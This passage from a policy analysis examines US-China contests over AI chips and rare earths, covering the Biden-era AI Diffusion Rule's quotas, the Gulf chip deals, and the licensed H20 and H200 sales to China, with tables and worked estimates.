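Neither side has been happy with the other's performance. The April licences let MOFCOM slow deliveries without breaking any announced promise, and US officials have complained all year that American companies aren't getting enough. The truce also didn't stop new measures. In August 2026 China tightened export controls on drones and their parts and put six American entities on a countermeasure list, in response to American restrictions on Chinese companies (China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026)).

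### A new chip rule and a summit in the same week

*China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. BIS strained this bargain in mid-November 2026 when it released the rule that requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

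Chinese officials responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's own Notice 61 would have reached just as far outside its borders. MOFCOM said the US rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also called for a return to consultation.

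Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They announced no agreement on chips or minerals. The Chinese government did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the truce in its account of the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war. The two sides did pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

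On 23 November BIS blacklisted Alibaba's subsidiary Apex over the Megaspeed affair. China's pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban was about to end, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. On 24 November MOFCOM instead extended it to 27 January (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). The next day, the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China.

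Observers can only guess why Beijing held back. According to China Money Network, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions inside the US administration and want to protect their relationship with Trump. Those divisions may be smaller than the officials think, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which also leads the trade talks. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne that China has learned not to fulfil its promises all at once, and that concessions it has held back are useful if the United States gets tougher. Beijing had another reason to wait, because Trump and Xi are due to meet again in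 Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### When a choke point keeps its value

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave this kind of contest its usual name in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that many global networks run through a few hubs, since each newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already has. Trade therefore leaves countries less equally dependent on each other than economists had often assumed. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. To exploit a hub, a government also needs the right laws and agencies. China had dominated rare earths for decades, but it acquired a legal tool like Notice 61 only in 2024.

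Their theory fits chips and rare earths fairly well, although a refinery is more a concentrated source of supply than a hub in a network. The panopticon effect, which is easy to overlook here, comes from licensing. A foreign manufacturer applying for a licence has to show MOFCOM who its customers are and what they make. With enough applications, MOFCOM could map Western supply chains, including the places where a shortage would hurt most.

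Using a choke point gives buyers a reason to escape it. A buyer gains from paying for a second source if

yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > extra yearly cost of the second source

Suppose a carmaker spends $5 million a year on Chinese magnets and could buy them elsewhere at double the price. If a stoppage would cost it $200 million, buying elsewhere is worth the extra $5 million a year once the yearly chance of a stoppage exceeds 2.5%. (These numbers are invented, but magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost.) Before 2025, a manager could have put the chance below that. After the spring and autumn of 2025, any sensible manager would put it higher, and a truce renewed two months at a time won't bring that estimate back below 2.5%.

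AI chips are different because they are expensive and the substitute is much worse. A Chinese developer that switches to Huawei's chips loses performance every day, which is a bigger loss than a little money. It therefore has good reason to keep buying or renting Nvidia's chips while it can, even if a cut-off is quite likely. As a result, a threat alone weakens American leverage slowly, while an actual ban sends customers to Huawei at once.

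Developing a second source of rare earths takes time, which gives China an advantage. When China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japan paid for mining in Australia and elsewhere, and its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. But prices collapsed after the scare, and the main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. MP Materials, which took over the mine, had technical help from the Chinese company Shenghe, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. Another of the October 2025 notices would have restricted exports of that know-how. Private investors also find it much harder to build a refinery if China can ruin it by lowering prices, which is why in July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for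 ten years.

A choke point thus lasts longest when its owner threatens more than it acts and when rivals need many years to build an alternative. It also lasts longer when buyers cannot stockpile. Chinese companies stocked up on foreign memory chips before the American rule took effect. American manufacturers would presumably like to do the same with dysprosium, but MOFCOM issues licenses too slowly for that. This keeps American buyers dependent while the truce lasts, whether MOFCOM intends it or simply has too many applications.

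### Does a cut-off damage cooperation on AI risk?

Critics of the chip controls often argue that they make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety. If the Chinese government believes the United States wants to hold back China's whole economy, it may see an American proposal on AI safety as another way to do that. Officials can also cancel AI talks to show displeasure. Chinese statements somewhat support this view. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to protest American restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

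Still, the delegation went to Geneva only seven months after the United States had tightened the chip ban. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety while most of the chip controls remained in force, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The pledge of further AI cooperation in Shenzhen came three days after the new rule on rented computing power. These events contradict a strong version of the claim that the United States has to choose between restricting chips and talking about AI.

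In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Chip controls have not led to a comparable public break in talks on AI. This suggests that Chinese leaders either care less about chips than about Taiwan, which seems likely, or find the AI talks useful.

Some people go further and argue that pressure is what gets a rival to negotiate. Their favourite precedent is NATO's 1979 decision to station new missiles in Europe while offering talks. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983 but later returned, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to ban the whole class of weapon. Pressure seemed to work faster in autumn 2025, when the deal in Busan came only three weeks after China's announcement, but it worked in both directions. The United States gave up its new rule and China gave up its new controls, which left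 export controls roughly where they had stood in September. The episode is therefore weak evidence that American restrictions win Chinese concessions.

The order of events can't show that pressure produced the AI talks either. The September 2026 agreement came ten months into the truce, after the United States had begun to allow some sales of the H200. This fits both the view that easing restrictions builds trust and the view that the remaining restrictions forced China to talk. Deciding between them would require several cases in which the United States tightened or loosened chip controls while little else changed, and there are none. Tariffs, Taiwan and the Miami summit are all at issue at the same time.

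A communications channel is also easy to agree to, because it requires almost nothing of either side and either can ignore it. Limits on AI development would be much harder for Beijing to accept, because Chinese officials would have to let outsiders count the chips in their data centres while the United States is trying to reduce that number. BIS could learn from an honest count how many chips had been smuggled in, and perhaps who had supplied them. The chip controls could therefore be a serious obstacle to that kind of cooperation, even though they haven't stopped the two presidents from promising to talk.

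## The AI Diffusion Rule and the chip deals that followed it

Megaspeed could order tens of thousands of Nvidia chips because US rules barely restricted sales to companies in Singapore and Malaysia. BIS had tried to change that on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, when it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send AI chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement depending on the country, the quantity and the customer. It was the first attempt at a worldwide graduated control, but BIS never enforced it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and it has since made chip deals with individual governments, mostly in the Gulf.

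### Three groups of countries

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let companies from 18 allies and partners import AI chips into their home countries without a licence. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial. That left a middle group of about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). BIS would normally approve licences for a country in this group until that country reached its quota, and then refuse them.

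The quota was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 gives about 49,900 chips. The rule's other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free purchases, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National quota with a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
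| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Small orders needed no licence and didn't count towards the quota. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this exemption covered the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities and hospitals. Subsidiaries shared their parent company's limit, so a company couldn't get more chips by splitting its order among them. But a smuggler could still have set up unrelated companies, and twelve of these could have bought as many H100s in a year as Megaspeed did in its largest recorded order.

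Because the quota was measured in processing performance, it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. A quota of 49,900 H100s allowed only about 21,900 B200s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, didn't count toward the quota.

### Approved data-centre operators

BIS had created an approval scheme for data centres in October 2024. Four government departments vetted each operator, and exporters could then ship chips to an approved site without separate licences, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Diffusion Rule split this approval into two types.

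Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could become universal operators, which needed only one approval to build data centres in most of the world. In exchange, each operator could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, could put at most 70,000 of them in India. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

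Companies from the middle group could become national operators, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build, and their government needed an agreement with the United States. Each national operator got its own allocation, which grew every quarter. Chips bought by either kind of operator didn't count against the host country's quota, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains.

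Approved operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Their server rooms couldn't have windows. They had to vet staff for ties to the Chinese government or army, remove Chinese AI chips from their supply chains and report twice a year how many chips they had at each site. National operators also had to list their customers and show they could prove their chips hadn't left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

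### The control on model weights

Chip limits would achieve less if a foreign buyer could copy a finished American model. The rule therefore restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS would presumptively deny licences for recipients based outside the allied group, but American and allied companies could keep their own weights in secure data centres in most countries.

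The control exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). These exemptions kept BIS from restricting abilities that anyone could download. They also made the control's reach depend on how far closed models were ahead of open ones. That lead was down to about three months in December 2026, so the control would now cover only the newest closed models.

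### A large data centre in Poland

Poland was in the middle group. If a Polish company had wanted a data centre with 60,000 H100s by the end of 2026, the chips would have had a combined TPP of about 950 million, more than Poland's entire quota. Ordinary licences wouldn't have been enough, even if nobody else in the country had bought any chips.

The Polish government could have doubled the quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. The project would then have fitted within the quota, leaving about 39,800 H100s for the rest of the country until the end of 2027. The company could also have become a national operator, with its own allocation of about 270,000 H100s by then, but it would have had to meet all the security requirements, and Poland would still have needed an agreement with the United States.

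The company could also have rented the chips from an American cloud firm with universal status. Because of the 7% limit, that firm would have needed the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s worldwide to put 60,000 in Poland, so only the largest cloud companies could have done it.

An approved operator with chips already in Poland still needed permission from BIS to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold there. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, 60,000 H100s could reach that threshold in about 58 days. The quotas were therefore too large to keep frontier training out of the middle group by themselves, so the rule depended on its restrictions on use, which are much harder to check than the number of chips.

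### Reasons and objections

The Biden administration wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails" while frontier training stayed in the United States and allied countries. The White House also said the rule would thwart smuggling and keep powerful AI from people who might use it for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. BIS presented the quotas as a three-year roadmap that would make the controls predictable for industry.

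Megaspeed's records support the argument about smuggling. They list orders by its Malaysian subsidiary for about 52,000 H100s and H200s, slightly more than Malaysia's quota for all three years. If the rule had applied to those orders, BIS would have had to examine them before the chips shipped, and it would have noticed one customer taking the whole national quota.

Some critics objected to the rule's graduated structure itself, so moving a few countries from one list to another wouldn't have satisfied them. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" on the day it came out and said that worldwide controls would do nothing for American security. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule implied a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and that it would probably backfire.

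Other complaints were about which countries the rule treated as allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group. The European Commission said that it was concerned about limits on "selected EU Member States" and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but moving a restricted chip from Germany to Poland would have required an American licence or an exemption. Rhodium Group described this as "fracturing the EU's internal market". Polish officials protested too. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained that the rule put friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India in a second tier, where customers now doubted that they could get enough American chips. BIS could have met most of these objections by adding countries to the allied list.

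Rhodium Group also warned that the caps and ratios might become obsolete as AI changed. That is a serious problem for any fixed number, but BIS planned to review the national quotas every year and hadn't set any beyond 2027.

Oracle, which rents out computing power, predicted that the limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The short-term risk was smaller than this suggested, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for buyers in China. The risk grows towards 2030, when Huawei may have chips to spare and foreign governments will remember whether American supply was reliable.

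The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), calling it essential for competing with China and stopping chip smuggling, and asking the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic trains its models mainly on American computing power, so the rule would have cost it less than it would have cost Nvidia.

### Withdrawn before it began

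Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a Gulf tour on which he announced several AI deals.

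BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule, which it did in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. That rule also added licence requirements for five countries. Until then, the regulations still required a licence for AI chips sent anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced the requirement only for some countries and for companies with a Chinese parent. Exporters had to read the agency's guidance to find out which parts of the law applied, which is why BIS had to restate its ownership test in May 2026.

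So nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. BIS published a dashboard to show how much of its quota each country had used, but last updated it in February 2025, three months before companies had to comply.

### The deals with Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on an AI framework in May 2025. News reports at the time said it covered up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. The first approvals, in November 2025, were much smaller. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each.

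Qatar got its deal a year later. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

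The table compares these amounts with what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the same kind of buyer. It assumes each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, the figure for a B200.

| Buyer | Chips authorised | H100s (approx.) | Limit under the Diffusion Rule, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | 35,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 at the end of 2025 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 35,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 at the end of 2025 |
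| QAI, Qatar | 100,000 through 2028 | 230,000 | 320,000 in 2027 |
| US operators in Qatar | 200,000 through 2028 | 460,000 | 7% of each company's total |

The Gulf companies haven't obviously received more than the Biden rule would have allowed them if BIS had approved them as national operators. But the limit in the Qatar announcement is set in number of chips rather than processing performance, so it gets looser as chips improve. If QAI's chips are on average more than 3.2 times as powerful as an H100, which is likely by 2028, QAI will exceed the old limit.

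A BIS rule in force since 10 July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets certain buyers import AI chips into the UAE without a licence. They are the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies that includes Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). BIS mentions no limit on quantity in its explanation of the rule. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or their own approval, so some may benefit less than the headlines suggested, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

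G42 and Core42 keep this access only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply to BIS again. Such a deadline gives Washington leverage, at least over future shipments, that a permanent approval wouldn't.

### What has arrived and who checks it

There is little public evidence of deliveries. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 84 megawatts would power about 42,000 chips.

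The main project in the UAE is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first 200 megawatts would be enough for around 100,000 chips, by the same estimate. In late October 2026, that capacity was still due to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Qatar's deal is only a few weeks old.

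BIS is responsible for checking compliance. It has an export control officer in the UAE and says it will continuously monitor Qatar's compliance with requirements on physical access, remote access and customer screening. The Commerce Department calls the requirements rigorous and compares them to those in its earlier deals in the region, but its announcement gives no technical standards or inspection schedule. The department also promotes the sales and presented the deal as a way to increase American chip exports.

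In September 2026, Saudi Arabia's Humain announced an Arabic language model commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)). Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved operator would have had to notify the US government of any cooperation with a Chinese company. Humain's agreement may well contain a similar duty, but the public can't check.

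### The American AI export programme

The Trump administration also wants to promote American AI in countries that have no chip deal. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which aims to get American AI technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government helps those it selects find finance and foreign customers. The packages still have to comply with export controls, including any licence requirements.

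Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund have started programmes to help developing countries pay for these packages, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. The State Department has added $200 million for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific. Phones may bring useful services to many people, but they don't enable a country to train or host large models.

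### Published tiers or negotiated deals?

Published tiers are easier to plan around than negotiated deals. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish company could have worked out from public numbers how many chips it could buy in 2027 and what it had to do to get more. Under the current system, a government without a deal can only guess what it would have to offer to get one. But the published numbers lasted only four months. BIS had issued them days before a change of president and without the agreement of the countries concerned, so the next administration could drop them without breaking a promise to anyone. A negotiated deal may last longer because the other government will complain if Washington backs out.

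The Diffusion Rule was better designed for checking compliance than the Gulf deals, at least at large sites, because it set public security standards and required outside assessors and regular chip counts. It was weaker for small buyers, who only had to sign a statement, and BIS could hardly have visited thousands of them. The Gulf deals concentrate chips in a few very large data centres, which are much easier to inspect. Applying the Diffusion Rule's public standards to those few sites would probably have made compliance easier to verify than either approach alone.

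It is harder to judge whether the rule or the deals are fairer. The Diffusion Rule gave every middle-group country the same quota regardless of population, which came to one H100 for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. Deals favour countries with money and strategic value, and Kenya can't match what the UAE and Qatar offer. BIS justified the UAE's treatment partly by the country's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and the Qatar announcement cites an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion.

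For the poorest countries, though, cost is a bigger obstacle than either system. Under the Diffusion Rule, a university in Nairobi could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and it doesn't need a deal to buy them now. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, those chips would cost about $52 million, not including a building and a reliable electricity supply.

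## The sale of H20 and H200 chips to China under conditions

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration began to license the sale of AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, first Nvidia's H20 and then the much stronger H200. This is the only case in which the United States has gone from refusing to sell chips to China to allowing sales under conditions. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips by May 2026, but Nvidia seems to have sold no more than about 100,000 of them, largely because the Chinese government didn't want its companies to buy many.

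### The H20 and the 15% share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The published thresholds hadn't changed, and the H20 still fell just below them. Few customers elsewhere wanted the chip, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

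Officials reversed course in July and promised licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for them. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308.

By then Beijing was less interested. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, citing calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied there were any, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter to late October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

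The arrangement also had a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers, forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia agreed to pay the 15%, which could support calling it part of a bargain rather than a tax, but this defence is weak because the company couldn't make the sales without agreeing. A court was unlikely to settle the question because the companies best placed to sue wanted the sales.

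For the H200, which Trump approved in December 2025, the government chose a legally safer arrangement. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must pass through the United States on their way to China so that customs can collect a 25% tariff. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, but critics can still argue that a duty on chips bound for China is in effect an export tax.

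Changing the legal form of the payment doesn't resolve the policy objection. Paying the US Treasury a quarter of the price doesn't make a chip that is too dangerous to sell any safer, and the licence for a safe chip shouldn't depend on the payment. The government also now earns more when BIS approves more sales.

### What the H200 adds

The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20 but only slightly faster memory. How much better it is therefore depends on the job:

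| | H20 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 6.7 |
| Writing for one user (tokens per second) | 57 | 69 | 1.2 |
| Writing for 200 users at once (tokens per second in total) | 2,100 | 13,700 | 6.5 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips | 380 days | 57 days | 6.7 |

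The three rows on reading and writing are best-case calculations for a model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers. To write one more token for each of its users, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory once, and do about 140 billion operations per user. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (70 GB ÷ memory bandwidth) and (users × 140 billion ÷ peak operations per second)

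With one user, memory limits both chips, and they perform almost equally. An H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 users, and an H200 at about 200. Real systems fall somewhere in between, because each user's conversation also takes up memory. The training row assumes that each chip reaches the same share of its peak performance as DeepSeek's H800s did.

The H20 is thus decent for running models but poor for training them. The H200 is good at both, so its approval was a bigger change than a step between two old Nvidia products might suggest. In about a day and a half, the 75,000 H200s allowed to one approved buyer could do as much calculation as DeepSeek-V3's whole training run.

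### The January 2026 conditions, one by one

BIS reserves the case-by-case review it introduced in January for exporters that certify a list of conditions. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certification, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The conditions vary a great deal in how far that is possible:

| Condition | What the exporter provides | Can BIS check it? |
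|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second | Specifications, and test results from an independent US laboratory | Yes, by measurement before export |
| Sales to China and Macau at most half of US sales of the same chip | Total US shipments | Mostly, from sales and customs records |
| No delay to any US order for advanced chips | Supply data | Partly, from order books |
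| No factory capacity diverted from US users | Supporting data | Hardly, since it depends on what the factory would otherwise have made |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | A confirmation | Names yes, later use no |
| Remote users screened | The buyer's procedures, and a list of remote users from China and seven other countries | The list yes, actual use no |
| No trained models passed to undisclosed users | A confirmation obtained through the buyer | No, because a model is a file |
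| Physical security at the site | A description | Only by a visit |

The laboratory test is the best of these conditions, and it works because every chip has to pass through the United States anyway. BIS can also revoke a laboratory's approval at any time. But the test shows only what the chip can do, and that was never the main uncertainty about an H200.

BIS measures the 50% cap in total processing performance, counted from the day the product first went on sale. The cap therefore rises as American customers buy more, and a chip that sells well in the US can be sold to China in very large numbers. AMD's licences cover at least 300,000 chips. If those are all MI325Xs, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 of them to American customers before it could export the full amount. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so only BIS can check whether it has.

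The condition on factory capacity is almost impossible to meet if taken literally. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a wafer used for one could usually have been used for the other. Nvidia could meet the condition more easily with chips it already had in stock. The rule also does not cover high-bandwidth memory, although every H200 uses some that could have gone into another AI chip.

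The last four conditions matter most for military use. BIS can check a list of remote users against its blacklists, but the customer in China keeps the records of who actually used the chips. American inspectors also can't visit a Chinese data centre unless the Chinese government cooperates.

BIS may not have carefully checked even what it could. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department says the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

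### What the licence records show

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential details of the licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

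Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is about a quarter. Nvidia alone had asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, and got permission for 75,000. The largest approvals, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists them, went to internet companies:

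| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD (carmaker) | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi (ride hailing) | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (video) | None listed | 75,000 |

In May, Quartz (2026) reported a limit of 75,000 chips per approved company. The records show that ByteDance and Tencent each got permission for twice that number, because a subsidiary could obtain AMD chips in addition to the parent's Nvidia chips. All of these companies could use the chips to train large models.

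Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That doesn't prove that BIS broke its own rule, because the list and the rule use different definitions, so the Pentagon can list a company that BIS doesn't regard as a military user. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), but Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. BIS was therefore licensing chips for a company that the Pentagon had publicly linked to the Chinese military, and the case for a country-wide ban had been that such companies can't be separated from the army.

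The committee also objected to some intermediaries named in Nvidia's applications, calling them possible smuggling fronts. One was Aivres, the Californian company that supplied servers to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The committee relied on public reports about the risk of diversion, and the naming of a company in an application doesn't show that BIS approved its role.

### How many chips arrived

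The records are dated 11 May 2026 and mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". Later evidence on deliveries comes from officials, Nvidia's accounts and unnamed people in the trade.

In January, China reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. It then told its technology companies to pause their orders while the government reviewed the security of their supply chains, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the following weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

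Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. Megaspeed paid about $30,000 per H200, including the rest of the server, and a chip alone would cost less, so Nvidia probably sold 80,000 to 100,000 chips. Tariffs on these sales would have raised up to $600 million for the Treasury. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

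Many more H200s may be in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage there because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports to the mainland (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips would sell for at least $15 billion. Either most of them still belong to Nvidia, which was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s for Chinese customers in August, or the number is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips are there, Washington can no longer stop them at its own border, and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time.

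### Beijing's own conditions

The Chinese government added its own conditions to the American ones. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each purchase. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The total might be under 200,000 chips. The government also wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland and pointed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run that many chips.

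These Chinese limits are graduated too, by quantity, use and location, and so far they have restricted the trade more tightly than BIS has. They are also easier to enforce, because Chinese officials can visit a Chinese company's data centre and ask how it uses the chips, while an American agency would find a "training only" rule almost impossible to check.

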